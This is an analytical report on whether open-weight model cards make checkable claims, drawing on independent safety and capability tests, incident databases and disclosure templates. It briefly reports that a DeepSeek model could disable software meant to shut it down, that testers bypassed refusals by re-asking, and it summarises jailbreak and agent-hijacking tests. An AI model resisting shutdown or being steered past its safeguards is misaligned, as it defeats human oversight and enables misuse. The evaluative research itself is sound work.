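DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's tests it was about eight months behind. On PortBench, which involves rewriting programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44%, compared with 78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. CAISI did not accuse DeepSeek of reporting false scores. DeepSeek had chosen benchmarks on which its model did well, so rerunning them would not have revealed the gap.

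Z.ai's claims about GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, partly held up. Z.ai called it the strongest open-source model on standard coding benchmarks and placed its ability between those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) agreed that it was probably the best open-weight model for coding, but rated it below even the older Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on PortBench, where Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%.

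CAISI isn't a neutral party. Its mandate includes assessing Chinese models as an adversary's, and the US commerce secretary used its 2025 results, when they were published, to argue that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". This makes its practice of naming its settings and first reproducing a developer's score more valuable. Z.ai or DeepSeek could rerun the public part of its tests.

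### Safety tests with no claim to check

For each subject in the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI notes what Z.ai had reported. It says Z.ai had reported no results on hacking ability, agent security or safeguards.

In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI added public jailbreaks. When working as an agent, it also resisted all the publicly known hijacking attacks, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document. But it refused none of the ten tasks in which CAISI asked it to develop working attacks on software, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. Z.ai had published no claims that these results could contradict, but it also missed the chance to take credit for the model's resistance to hijacking.

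Two government agencies, UK AISI and the American CAISI, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together before its weights were public. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared four days before the weights were due to be released. The testers gave the model 41 tasks in attacking the software engine behind the Chrome browser and ten attempts at breaking into a simulated company network. K3 completed the whole network attack once, and its safeguards did not block the attempts. The agencies don't cite any claim by Moonshot about misuse. CAISI's December 2025 evaluation of the earlier Kimi K2 Thinking covered only abilities and political censorship, so it can't support or undermine a claim about refusals.

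Britain's AI Security Institute also tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 70 hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. The institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* places them four to seven months behind the best closed models. V4 Pro occasionally refused, but the testers got around this by asking again a few times. A refusal rate based on one attempt per question would therefore overstate the protection against a persistent attacker. DeepSeek's documentation for V4 contains no refusal rate.

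Chinese organizations have done similar work. Concordia AI's monitoring platform covers models from 15 developers, and *10 key insights*, its summary for the third quarter of 2025, describes weak safeguards in many of them. On one test of harmful biology questions, only 15% of the models refused more than 80% of the time, and 35% refused less than 20% of the time. Concordia AI found open-weight and closed models about equally safe except in biology, and it criticized developers' own assessments for lacking common standards and independent checks. When it tested a DeepSeek model in November 2026, the model broke safety rules much more often without guardrails than with them.

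Fangcun AI, a Beijing group, ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash through the company's public service in October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), Fangcun found the model safer than earlier V4 versions in several respects but still capable of disabling software meant to shut it down. The V4.1-Flash model card contains no safety claims, so the findings don't contradict it.

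OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) makes the testable claim that both models generally score within one or two points of the closed model o4-mini on a standard test of forbidden content. Outsiders have mostly tested something else. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b, working as an agent, carried out most of the harmful tasks that attackers gave it directly, and did much worse than closed models. This is worrying for anyone who builds agents with it, but OpenAI's claim could still be accurate, because a model can refuse to write hateful text and still steal a password when the request looks like routine office work.

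### Why honest testers disagree

A model's score can change with the prompt. Z.ai recommends that users ask GLM-5.2 for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. CAISI followed this advice on its mathematics tests and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it. Z.ai can therefore report a score honestly even if users who type only the question get a lower one.

Hosting services are another source of disagreement, because many people use open-weight models through a company that runs them. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, counted 23 providers of DeepSeek-V3/R1 in late 2025. Providers may compress the weights, add safety filters or limit how much text the model can read. The study measured speed, price and reliability, not how much safety varies, but it shows that a model's name is not enough to identify what someone tested.

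Filters make comparisons between open and closed models especially difficult. *CyberDualEval* (2026) tested three open-weight and seven closed models on hacking tasks. Of the 5,614 refusals recorded for the closed models, 5,586 came from the provider's filters or from switching the request to another model, so the closed models themselves had hardly any chance to refuse. The comparison is still fair for someone choosing between a filtered service and a downloaded model, but it provides little evidence about which model was trained to behave better.

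*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared K3 on Moonshot's service, with a filter and step-by-step reasoning switched on, to K3 on another company's service, with neither. This comparison changed three things at once, so any difference in K3's behavior could come from the filter, the reasoning or the host.

Outsiders' reports are usually more detailed than developers' own, but they can also be wrong. *Is GPT-OSS Good?* (2025) gives the larger gpt-oss model 64% on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and the smaller one 69%. CAISI measured 85.5% for gpt-oss on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the same test. The paper presents the larger model's low scores as a surprising fact about the models, but a fault in the paper's test set-up seems a more likely explanation.

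Developers could resolve some of these disagreements by replying to the testers, but public replies are scarce. AsiaOne reports that DeepSeek did not immediately respond to a request for comment on Fangcun's findings. DeepSeek's December 2026 policy may be an indirect reply to its critics. ChinaTechNews reports that the policy refers to red lines from a framework that Concordia AI published with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, but this doesn't show that Concordia AI's test prompted it.

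## Do specific disclosures predict later incidents or follow-up?

No published study appears to have tested whether open-weight models with more specific release documents later have more or fewer incidents. The closest work on model cards compares the topics developers warn about with the topics of recorded incidents across the whole field. Other researchers have linked individual incidents to earlier warnings, but only to warnings in companies' financial filings. The evidence on follow-up, meaning what developers and users do after a model is released, is only slightly better.

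### Stated risks and recorded incidents

Rao and colleagues compared the risks mentioned in Hugging Face cards with the 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of January 2025. Volunteer editors compile the database from media reports. The team used GPT-4o to sort the incidents into the same seven categories as the 37,401 risk mentions from the cards.

| Category | Share of risks in model cards | Share of incidents |
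|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| System failures and limitations | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | Under 1% | 2% |

Developers wrote mostly about bias and technical failure, which together make up about half of the incidents. The largest gap between the risks they described and the incidents is in malicious use. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone account for 15% of incidents, including one in which criminals used deepfake videos to cheat immigrants to Canada out of thousands of dollars. Academic lists of AI risks, which Rao's team also analyzed, match the incidents much more closely on this point, with 17% of their entries on malicious use.

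This table could help developers decide what to warn about, but it can't show that the warnings in any model's card predicted harm from that model. Suppose one developer warns only about bias and another only about fraud. Criminals then use the first model for fraud, and the second turns out to be biased. Bias and fraud each make up half of the warnings and half of the incidents, so the shares match even though neither developer warned about what happened with its own model.

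Many of the incidents don't involve a downloadable model either. In one, a warehouse robot ruptured a can of bear spray and injured workers. In another, the first female "CEO" in a Google image search was a Barbie doll. The comparison also doesn't filter incidents by date, so one counts even if it happened years before anyone wrote the cards.

The size of the gaps is uncertain too. Rao and colleagues included duplicates among the 37,401 mentions, so a bias warning pasted into hundreds of cards was counted hundreds of times. The incident shares also depend on the database. Using the same seven categories, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) found in *Whose Risks Count?* that malicious use made up 43% of 9,001 incidents from three combined databases. Developers almost certainly write too little about misuse compared with how often it makes the news, but the exact ratio of 22 to 4 is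 unreliable.

### Evidence from company filings

Allmendinger's team also linked individual incidents to earlier disclosures. They could do this for companies that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, because these companies must describe their important risks. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed reports both before and after the incident. In 852 of them (45%), the company had already disclosed that type of risk, such as discrimination or security flaws.

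Much of this apparent foresight could be luck, because a company that lists many types of risk will often happen to include whatever goes wrong. The researchers tested this by shuffling the risk types among each company's incidents within a year. For system failures, companies had disclosed the risk beforehand in 62% of the actual cases and 54% of the shuffled ones, so foresight added only eight points. For harms to society, such as disinformation, the figures were 1% for actual cases and 29% for shuffled ones. Companies hardly ever disclosed these risks, even when they disclosed many others.

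Many of the matching warnings were also generic. Allmendinger and colleagues used two AI models to examine 94 incidents for which the company had disclosed the risk both before and after the incident. One model classified the filing as describing the harm for the same kind of system in 46 cases and only in general terms in 43; the other five did not match. Microsoft's sentence "AI algorithms may be flawed" counted as a general match when Bing Chat gave false answers in long conversations. Tesla supplied 26 of the 46 specific matches, mostly because its filings describe crashes with its Autopilot system engaged. Because Tesla accounts for so many of the specific matches, it would be hard to separate the effect of specificity from other differences between Tesla and the other companies.

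A more basic problem is that the study includes only incidents, so it can't show whether companies that disclosed a risk had more or fewer incidents than companies that didn't. To compare them, researchers also need data on companies or models that had no incidents.

Li, No and Wang (2018), in *SEC's cybersecurity disclosure guidance and disclosed cybersecurity risk factors*, found that the presence of a cybersecurity warning in a company's annual report was associated with later reported incidents. After the SEC issued guidance on such warnings in October 2011, the association was no longer statistically significant. The researchers suggest that the guidance may have led companies to include a warning whatever their actual risk. The presence of a risk section in a model card could become similarly uninformative if a template or rule makes everyone include one.

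The wording of risk disclosures can still help predict incidents. Wang, Kannan and Ulmer (2013), in *The Association Between the Disclosure and the Realization of Information Security Risk Factors*, used the text of companies' security warnings to classify which companies would later announce a breach, with about 77% accuracy. How much the text helped depends on how common breaches were. If 75% of the companies had none, guessing "no breach" every time would be almost as accurate. Breaches were also less likely to follow warnings that discussed mitigation. Florackis, Louca and colleagues used companies' disclosures to build a measure of cybersecurity risk that predicts future attacks.

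*The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) is the most direct test of specificity. It counts the names, places, organizations, dates, percentages and sums of money in a company's risk section and divides by the number of words. A sentence about relying on Microsoft for supplies in China is therefore more specific than one about relying on a supplier in some region. Share prices moved more when companies filed more specific risk sections, which suggests that investors learned something from them. The paper also uses valuations from Morgan Stanley analysts, who published an optimistic and a pessimistic valuation of each company alongside their main one. A wide gap between the two indicates an uncertain future. The gap reliably predicted how far the share price would be from the main valuation a year later, but only for companies with more specific disclosures.

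Specific disclosures seem to help readers judge risk, which is a good reason to want them in model cards too. But Hope and colleagues did not find that companies with specific disclosures had fewer bad surprises, and the comparison with models is limited. A listed company has a share price every trading day, while most models will never appear in an incident database. Companies also face legal liability for misleading filings, whereas most model cards are voluntary. Counting names and numbers would also work badly on a model card, because a developer could get a high score by listing mathematics benchmarks.

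### Why incidents are hard to connect to models

The main obstacle is that incident records rarely identify an open-weight model. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) tried to match 1,389 incidents from the AI Incident Database to companies listed in the US. In 398 cases the record named only generic or individual actors, and in another 400 they could not identify the organization confidently. More than half of the incidents therefore could not be confidently matched to an organization, let alone to a specific model or version.

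Attribution is especially poor for misuse. Allmendinger and colleagues found no named company behind 1,706 of their 3,828 incidents of malicious use. The victim of a deepfake scam, for example, usually can't tell which model produced the video. Misuse, the harm that developers most neglect in their warnings, is therefore also among the hardest to trace back to a model card.

An open-weight model may also be running inside another company's product. Allmendinger and colleagues counted suppliers of components, such as general-purpose models, as well as the companies that provided or used the finished systems, but this added only 53 incidents to their 1,901. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that the databases depend on public or volunteered information and mostly record incidents at a high level, which may help explain why so few were added. Developers can't easily supply the missing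 information if they can't monitor how their weights are used.

Popularity causes a different problem. A model that more people use will tend to have more incidents of every kind, however safe it is. Consider two invented models:

| | Osprey | Wren |
|---|---|---|
| Risk statements | Specific | Generic |
| Downloads | 60 million | 5 million |
| Incidents | 12 | 3 |
| Incidents per million downloads | 0.2 | 0.6 |

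Osprey, whose risk statements were specific, had 12 incidents and Wren had 3, but Wren had three times as many per download. The difference per download could be chance. If the two models were equally risky per download, Wren would still have three or more of the 15 incidents about one time in ten.

Downloads are an imperfect measure of use. A company may download a model once and serve it to millions of people, or its software may download the model again every night. People may also use compressed copies under other names. Still, comparing counts per download is much better than comparing raw counts. The correction matters most if popular models also have better model cards, although Chae and colleagues found no such relationship among the 500 most downloaded models.

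News coverage distorts the counts further. A journalist is probably more likely to name a famous model than an obscure fine-tuned copy, and a famous model may also get several entries for one event. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains that the OECD's incident monitor automatically collects news articles and processes them in four-day windows. Coverage of an incident often continues for months, so the monitor can split one incident into several entries. Similarly, according to *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), NASA warns that the reports pilots and others voluntarily send to its aviation safety system can't be used to estimate how often incidents happen or whether they are becoming more common.

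Using the wrong date can make a disclosure seem to predict a harm that had already begun. For incidents where Allmendinger and colleagues knew both when the harm began and the date in the database, the median delay between the two was 117 days. When they used the database date for every incident, 106 more incidents appeared to follow a disclosure, because companies had added the warning after the harm began but before the database date. A study of model cards would have the same problem if it used the current card instead of the one at release.

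Finally, riskier models may come with more specific disclosures. In *The information content of mandatory risk factor disclosures in corporate filings* (2014), Campbell and colleagues found that companies facing more risk disclosed more risk factors. If developers behave the same way, models with detailed warnings could have more incidents even if the warnings prevented some. Detailed warnings could also go with fewer incidents without being the cause, because a well-funded developer may both write a better model card and do more to make the model safe.

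Disclosure might also change which models offenders choose. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026), a paper on AI-generated child sexual abuse material, warns that openness about safeguards helps offenders find models that lack them. A developer who described strong safeguards might see fewer incidents because offenders had moved to another model.

### A study that could answer the question

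Researchers could get around some of these problems with a count model, a statistical method for comparing how often events happen. They would start with a large group of open-weight models, including those with no known incidents, and score each model's release documents from 0 to 3 for specificity. The people scoring them should not know which models later had incidents. Other researchers would then count the incidents in the year after release that they could trace to each model. The basic equation would be:

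log(expected incidents) = log(downloads) + a + b × specificity + other factors

Here a sets the overall rate, and including log(downloads) in this form makes the equation compare incidents per download. The quantity of interest is b, and e^b is the rate ratio. If e^b were 0.8, each extra point of specificity would be associated with 20% fewer incidents per download. The other factors would include the type of model, its capabilities, its release date, the developer's size and the amount of press coverage.

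A few developers would probably account for most of the incidents. In Allmendinger's study, five companies accounted for 76% of incidents. The analysis would therefore have to allow for similarities between models from the same developer. It would also need a count model, such as negative binomial regression, that allows a few models to have far more incidents than the rest.

Comparing different harms within each model might be more convincing. Suppose a model's developer describes bias in detail but gives only a vague warning about fraud. If specific disclosure goes with fewer incidents, the model's ratio of bias incidents to fraud incidents should be lower than the ratio across all models. The model's popularity would affect both counts, so it would largely cancel out. Press coverage would partly cancel out too, though journalists may find some harms more newsworthy than others.

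Neither design helps much if there are too few incidents. Suppose researchers compare two groups of models with equal total downloads, one with specific documents and one with generic ones, and find about 20 incidents in each. The standard error of the log rate ratio is roughly √(1/20 + 1/20), or 0.32. For the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level, one group's incident rate would have to be about e^(1.96 × 0.32), or 1.9, times the other's. Even if the true ratio were 1.9, researchers would miss it about half the time with a study of this size.

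| Incidents in each group | Smallest observed ratio that stands out from chance | True ratio a study would detect 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| 50 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 200 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

These figures are approximate and somewhat optimistic because they treat every incident as independent. Detecting a 20% reduction would take roughly 300 incidents in each group. Chincholikar and Chawla had 307 in total, for listed companies of every kind over more than seven years. Incidents that name an open-weight model are presumably much rarer.

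Their study also tested whether companies were more likely to report severe incidents than minor ones, but only seven of the 307 incidents led to any substantive disclosure. Even if companies had been three times as likely to report severe incidents, the study would have had only a 23% chance of detecting the difference, so its negative result is weak evidence that severity doesn't matter. A small study of model cards that found no effect would be similarly uninformative.

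### Do developers revise their cards?

Revisions are easier to study than incidents because Hugging Face keeps the history of each repository, but nobody seems to have measured how often developers revise a card after someone finds a problem. In a preliminary analysis, Schölzel found that developers rarely update a finished card. Mamirov and colleagues write that capability updates, training changes and new safety measures rarely lead to new documentation, but they don't give a count.

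In Schölzel's data, having a risk section was associated with about 20 more likes within the same repository. Users may prefer models with fuller cards, or a popular model's users may ask for more information until the developer adds it. The analysis can't distinguish between these explanations, and only the second would be follow-up.

Companies don't revise their filings much after an incident either. Allmendinger's study found 845 incidents where the company had disclosed the type of risk involved both before and after. Companies left the relevant passage unchanged in 45% of these cases and made changes that added nothing about the risk in another 44%. They added information about the type of risk in 8%, referred to the technology, product or harm involved in under 3%, and reported the incident itself in about 1%.

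Companies also didn't usually start disclosing a risk because of their own experience. They disclosed a new type of AI risk 972 times, and only 6% of those disclosures came within a year of an incident of that type at the same company. More than a quarter of the 972 came in the first three months of 2024, the first annual reporting season after ChatGPT had been out for a full year, so companies seem to have been reacting to AI in general.

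Serious events may be an exception. In *Is cybersecurity risk factor disclosure informative?*, Chen, Henry and Jiang compared companies that had suffered data breaches with similar companies that had not. The breached companies wrote more about cybersecurity risk afterwards, but only if the breach was severe. Model developers may also need a severe incident before they revise their model cards, and they have less reason to respond to one because most face no penalty for leaving an old card in place.

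### What happens to users' questions?

Each Hugging Face repository has a discussion page where users can ask the developer questions. In *Answering User Questions about Machine Learning Models through Standardized Model Cards*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer studied 11,278 discussions containing questions, which they collected in January 2024. They estimate that developers could have answered 42.5% of the questions in advance by following a standard model card template.

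Toma and colleagues say in their abstract that 40.1% of questions "remain open without any response", but this is a share of only the discussions still marked open. As a share of all the discussions with questions, it is 28.8%. Adding the few that someone closed without replying brings the total without a response to 31%. Another 43% of all questions got a reply within a day. Toma and colleagues say that a question is unlikely to get a response after the first 24 hours, but by their counts 46% of those still waiting at that point eventually did.

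Discussions typically had two responses when the developer's team took part and none when it didn't. This suggests that other users often can't supply the missing information, perhaps because only the developer knows how the model was made.

Most of these questions are about building and running models, though, and the study doesn't report how many concern risk. It shows that better cards would save users a lot of waiting, but not that developers ignore safety concerns. The number of questions would also be a poor measure of a card's quality, since a model may attract few questions because its card is excellent or because nobody uses it.

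### Do disclosed weaknesses get fixed or studied?

In some cases, publishing a specific weakness seems to have led to improvement. Allmendinger and colleagues cite an independent audit that published the error gaps between groups in commercial AI systems, and the providers later narrowed those gaps. They also cite a study of US mines in which injuries fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial reports. In both cases, the published information was concrete enough for outsiders to check for improvement.

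Allmendinger and colleagues attribute other fixes to regulators, courts or the press, not to the companies' own disclosures. The driverless car company Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in October 2023. Snap added safeguards to its chatbot, and Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition after a $650 million privacy settlement.

All of these companies controlled the systems they changed, but people who have downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it after the developer releases a corrected version. A fair measure of follow-up would therefore include how many people switched to the corrected version, as well as whether the developer released one.

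No one appears to have counted how often researchers follow up on weaknesses that developers disclose in model cards. This could be measured by searching later papers for the test or failure that the developer named. Specific statements probably get more follow-up, because a researcher can try to lower a 31% failure rate on role-play requests, but "may generate harmful content" doesn't identify which requests cause the problem.

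## Why are so many statements generic, and what makes them more specific?

Developers probably write generic risk statements because a specific one usually requires a test, and many of them have little reason to run the test or publish the result. The evidence for this is mainly one set of interviews and one large statistical study, and both have gaps. Researchers have built tools and templates to help developers write better statements. The tools did fairly well in small studies, but those studies did not follow developers releasing real models.

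### What ten interviewees said

Alongside their survey of release documents, Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people about why developers report so little. Five worked for companies, two for nonprofits, and one for a civil society organization, and the other two were academics.

One interviewee, who works on model design at an American company, said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". They also said that bias was not a priority and that, given the political climate, "it's something we downplay". An interviewee at a Canadian company called the environment a touchy subject and said companies report nothing because they don't want to look bad.

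Commercial motives can also lead to more testing. One of the academics said companies worry that toxic output could damage their reputations, but see less reputational risk in bias or uneven performance. This fits the survey, in which developers covered sensitive content better than any other topic.

These are the views of a few people, and the remarks about product adoption and bias all come from one of them. The interview guide called for showing interviewees charts of the survey results before asking what had caused the trends, so their answers don't independently confirm the decline. None of the interviewees worked in China, where Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai are based. The interviewees are anonymous, so readers can't tell whether any of their employers release open-weight models.

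The latest scores don't fit the explanation perfectly either, because reporting on bias improved around the time the interviewee said companies were downplaying it, though only in a small number of releases.

### Missing tests, cost and fear of liability

Reuel and colleagues distinguish between topics that developers choose to neglect and topics they don't know how to test. They put environmental impact in the first group, because developers used to report it and then mostly stopped. One academic said that bias depends heavily on context and that "there are no evals" for it. A company employee described designing new evaluations as "incredibly time consuming", and a nonprofit employee mentioned a lack of research staff.

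A lack of accepted tests excuses some omissions more than others. Reuel and colleagues use it to explain why developers rarely report on the working conditions of people who label data, but a company can report what it pays those workers without a benchmark.

Limited resources are probably a serious obstacle for small developers. In *Responsible AI in the OSS* (open-source software), Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues examined 456,545 ready-to-use models on Hugging Face in June 2024 and found that individuals had contributed about 88% of them. Someone working alone may have 40 minutes to write a decent model card but probably can't organize a team of testers. The researchers also suggest, but did not test, that developers may fear losing users if they disclose too many risks.

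Fear of liability is another plausible reason for generic statements, though it is less well documented. A developer can warn users that a model "may produce harmful content" without admitting to any particular fault, whereas publishing a 31% failure rate shows that it knew about the problem. Reuel and colleagues recommend safe harbors, which would give some legal protection to developers who report problems in good faith, but none of the interviewees they quote describes withholding a result for legal reasons.

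### Developers who report tests also report more risks

Chakraborti and colleagues found that developers had filled in the risk section of the model card for only 2.2% of 456,545 models, not counting placeholder text. A month later, the risk catalogue found real risk content in a similar share of cards, 2.1%.

The researchers then studied 7,092 models with public training data and a known size. (The paper's abstract gives 7,902, but the methods and results give 7,092.) Developers had reported an evaluation for 23.2% of these models and documented risks for 7.9%.

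Models with a reported evaluation had about 2.5 times the odds of also having risk documentation, after adjusting for size, popularity, team size and other factors. For example, if 6% of models without a reported evaluation had risk documentation, about 14% of models with a reported evaluation would have it.

Models with a carbon emissions figure had almost nine times the odds of having risk documentation. Measuring emissions doesn't teach a developer about bias, so this result and the one for testing may both partly reflect conscientious developers who fill in every section. Testing may also help developers discover risks to write about, but the testing result doesn't prove it.

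Competition may instead discourage developers from documenting risks. The sample included 789 models that had entered the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's ranking of language models by their average score on six benchmarks. Developers had documented risks for 8.7% of these models. The odds of risk documentation were 53% lower for models that scored one standard deviation higher, which would reduce a rate of 9% to a little over 4%.

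Chakraborti and colleagues suggest that leaderboards draw attention away from safety and that a high score may make further testing seem unnecessary. But only about 69 of the 789 models had risk documentation, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The study also compared different models at a single point in time, so it can't show that developers wrote less about risk because they were competing.

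Limited resources can't be the whole explanation. Larger teams documented risks more often, but on the leaderboard, models from companies had about 80% lower odds of having their risks documented than otherwise similar models. Developers of medical and financial models were no more likely to document risks than other developers, even though mistakes in those fields can be especially harmful.

The study measured whether developers wrote anything about risk, not whether what they wrote was specific, so "May produce biased output" would presumably count. It also excluded most of the best-known open-weight models because it required public training data.

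### Prompting developers as they write

*Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether reminders during development would improve model documentation. The researchers first examined documentation for 132 models from Hugging Face, GitHub and company websites. About 35% discussed bias or ethics, and fewer than 10% included concrete measurements. Hugging Face had already adopted the term "model card" and published training materials, but only one of the 50 Hugging Face cards in the sample discussed ethics or bias.

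A few developers wrote much more specific documentation. Nvidia warned that its PeopleNet model, which detects people, bags and faces, might not perform as expected on objects that are smaller than 10 by 10 pixels or have more than 20% of their area hidden. A user can test this warning with a few photographs.

Bhat and colleagues concluded that developers treat documentation as an afterthought, so they built DocML, a tool for documenting a model while it is still in development. DocML adds a panel to JupyterLab, a program in which many data scientists write and run code. The panel lists the sections of a model card, explains each one and links to good examples. Before exporting the card, DocML warns the user about empty sections.

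Sixteen people took part in the test, half of them using the DocML tool. They spent about 20 minutes choosing a model and improving its documentation, then another 20 building a new model and updating the card. Three people, all in the DocML group, added information about ethics, such as the model's use of race and ethnicity data. This is encouraging, but even if the tool had no effect, there would be a one in ten chance that all three were in that group.

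DocML didn't help people correct false statements. The researchers planted three inconsistencies between the card and the code, giving each group 24 chances to correct one. People with DocML corrected 9 and people without it corrected 10.

The researchers acknowledge that their laboratory study can't properly measure the effect of reminders, because they had just told both groups about model cards. They released the code, but the study doesn't show whether developers would use DocML in their own work. Hugging Face's experience suggests that many would ignore it, since developers there left most risk sections blank and DocML's warning about empty sections is also only a reminder.

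### Drafting risk reports automatically

In *RiskRAG*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), who also compiled the risk catalogue, present a program that drafts the risk section of a model card for the developer to correct. Sixteen developers helped design it, and they said they usually concentrated on the technical parts of a card and often overlooked risks. Some risk sections may therefore be thin because the developer has not thought about what could go wrong.

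RiskRAG draws on 2,672 model cards with unique risk sections and 649 recorded incidents. It first finds the cards of similar models and incidents involving the same kind of task. GPT-4o then rewrites the risks as short phrases and matches them to likely uses and mitigations. RiskRAG prioritizes risks that affect several uses or have already caused real harm.

Rao and colleagues tested RiskRAG on popular models whose developers had written about risk. Using the ten most similar cards, RiskRAG found 75% of the risks the developers had listed, but only 20% of its suggestions matched a listed risk. Rao and colleagues explain that many of the other suggestions were relevant risks that developers had left out. Some were wrong, such as a warning that one model might create misleading images when it can't create images.

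The drafts also vary in how specific they are. For the image model CLIP, RiskRAG suggested that performance falls when images are resized, which anyone can test. Another suggestion, "undermines user trust by providing inappropriate suggestions", would fit almost any chatbot. Even the specific suggestions come from other models' cards or incidents, and nobody has tested them on the new model. The drafts are therefore useful as a list of things to test, but publishing them unchanged would add more untested warnings.

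In the first user study, 50 developers read an ordinary model card for one model and a RiskRAG report for another. After reading each, they wrote an email asking a manager to approve the model for screening job applicants. Seventy-four percent preferred RiskRAG. The developers rated its mitigation advice 4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.1 for the ordinary cards, but there was no clear difference in how relevant the two were to the task.

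In the second study, 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals chose between two models for a media company. They then read either RiskRAG reports or the original cards' risk sections and could change their choice. Each person did this once with each type of report, using different models. Three of the researchers graded the participants' written explanations. Developers and designers gave better explanations after reading RiskRAG reports, but the improvement among media professionals could have been due to chance.

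After reading RiskRAG reports, 82% of developers changed their choice of model, compared with 76% after reading ordinary model cards. The study can't show whether people chose better models, because the researchers deliberately picked pairs of models with no right answer. Developers and media professionals became less confident after reading about risks. The drop was slightly larger with RiskRAG, but the difference was not statistically significant.

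The ordinary cards in both studies had unusually full risk sections, which makes the preference for RiskRAG more impressive. But participants only read the reports, so the studies don't show whether developers would write better cards with RiskRAG's help. Rao and colleagues propose building RiskRAG into sites such as Hugging Face but don't report that any site has done so.

Asking developers directly may work better, at least for large companies, which disclosed more when contacted for the Foundation Model Transparency Index.

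### The Safety Card, field by field

Chae and colleagues propose a Safety Card, a long form for developers of open-weight models. They put more emphasis on how a developer made the model than on its test scores. The table covers the form's main parts, with an assessment of what an outsider could check.

| Part of the card | What the developer fills in | What an outsider with the weights could check |
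|---|---|---|
| Origin of the model | The base model, any merging, and other models that supplied training data or feedback | Sometimes the base model, but rarely how much training data came from elsewhere |
| Alignment methods | The types of safety training, whether people or an AI gave the feedback, and any red-teaming | Very little |
| Behaviour under misuse | Responses to direct requests, rewording, role-play, gradual escalation and jailbreaks | The results, if the developer also gives the prompts and settings |
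| Open-weight risks | How someone could remove the safeguards and how much effort it would take | Whether the method works, with enough skill and computing power |
| Quantitative evidence (optional) | Benchmark scores and whether the code and data are available | The scores, if the code and data are available |
| Known failures | Specific failures and anything the developer did not test | Whether the failures occur |
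| Derivative models | A notice that the results apply only to this release | Whether people who modify the model publish new tests |

The Safety Card's section on origins would cover influences from other models, which current cards rarely disclose in a standard way. A model trained on a closed model's answers may learn its patterns of refusing or complying, and anyone who builds on the new model would want to know this. The developer would name the other model, say what it contributed and estimate how much of the training data came from it.

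The part on alignment methods covers training meant to make a model follow rules about acceptable behavior. Developers state whether they used human feedback, AI feedback or both. If they used AI feedback, they name the AI and state how much of its feedback people checked. These details are specific, but an outsider usually can't confirm them without the company's records.

The section on misuse is the most promising. In Chae and colleagues' example, a developer writes that the model refuses 95% of direct harmful requests and gives the size of the test set, who or what judged the answers, and the date. However, the form doesn't require a percentage, so a developer could write "usually refuses" instead.

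Other parts also allow vague answers. A developer can tick "Resists role-play jailbreaks" without any agreed standard for resistance. One box on open-weight risks states that no technical mechanism can enforce limits on use, and another states that safety properties don't automatically carry over to derivative models. Both statements are generic because they would be true of practically any open-weight model.

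### Can a complete card still be uncheckable?

A developer could complete every recommended part of the Safety Card without giving outsiders enough information to repeat any of its tests. Suppose a developer reports that its model, the imaginary Heron-8B, refused 95% of 400 direct requests in a March 2026 test scored by judge model J. An outsider then measures a refusal rate of 88% on 400 other requests. The developer can reply that those requests were harder or that the original test included a system prompt. The outsider can't check either explanation, because this section of the card has no space for the prompts, the system prompt or the sampling settings.

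The section on quantitative evidence is the most checkable part of the card, because outsiders can rerun a well-described test, but it is optional. It also contains the form's only question about whether code and data are available. Chae and colleagues reasonably argue that readers can't fully understand a model's safety without knowing which other models influenced it, but outsiders can rarely confirm that history from the model's weights.

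This choice helps volunteers with no testing budget, who can still describe where the model came from. But the form could require developers to describe the method for any result they choose to report. Those with no results could write "not tested", which would take almost no effort and still be informative.

### How STREAM compares

STREAM (McCaslin et al.), by contrast, sets out 28 criteria in six categories for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, along with examples of good reporting. Developers can use it as a checklist, and outsiders can use it to grade reports. It covers the details that the Safety Card leaves out, such as how the developer elicited the model's capabilities and whether people checked an automatic grader.

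Meeting every STREAM criterion would give readers a much better basis for judging a test than completing the Safety Card would. But STREAM v1 covers only chemical and biological evaluations, while the Safety Card also covers bias, medical advice, self-harm and child safety. Few ordinary developers run biological tests, and their model cards almost never mention weapons.

The Safety Card and STREAM would work well together. The card could supply the list of topics and the model's history, and each test result could follow rules like STREAM's. Many of those rules, such as reporting the number of questions and checking the grader, would apply equally well to a test for phishing or bias.

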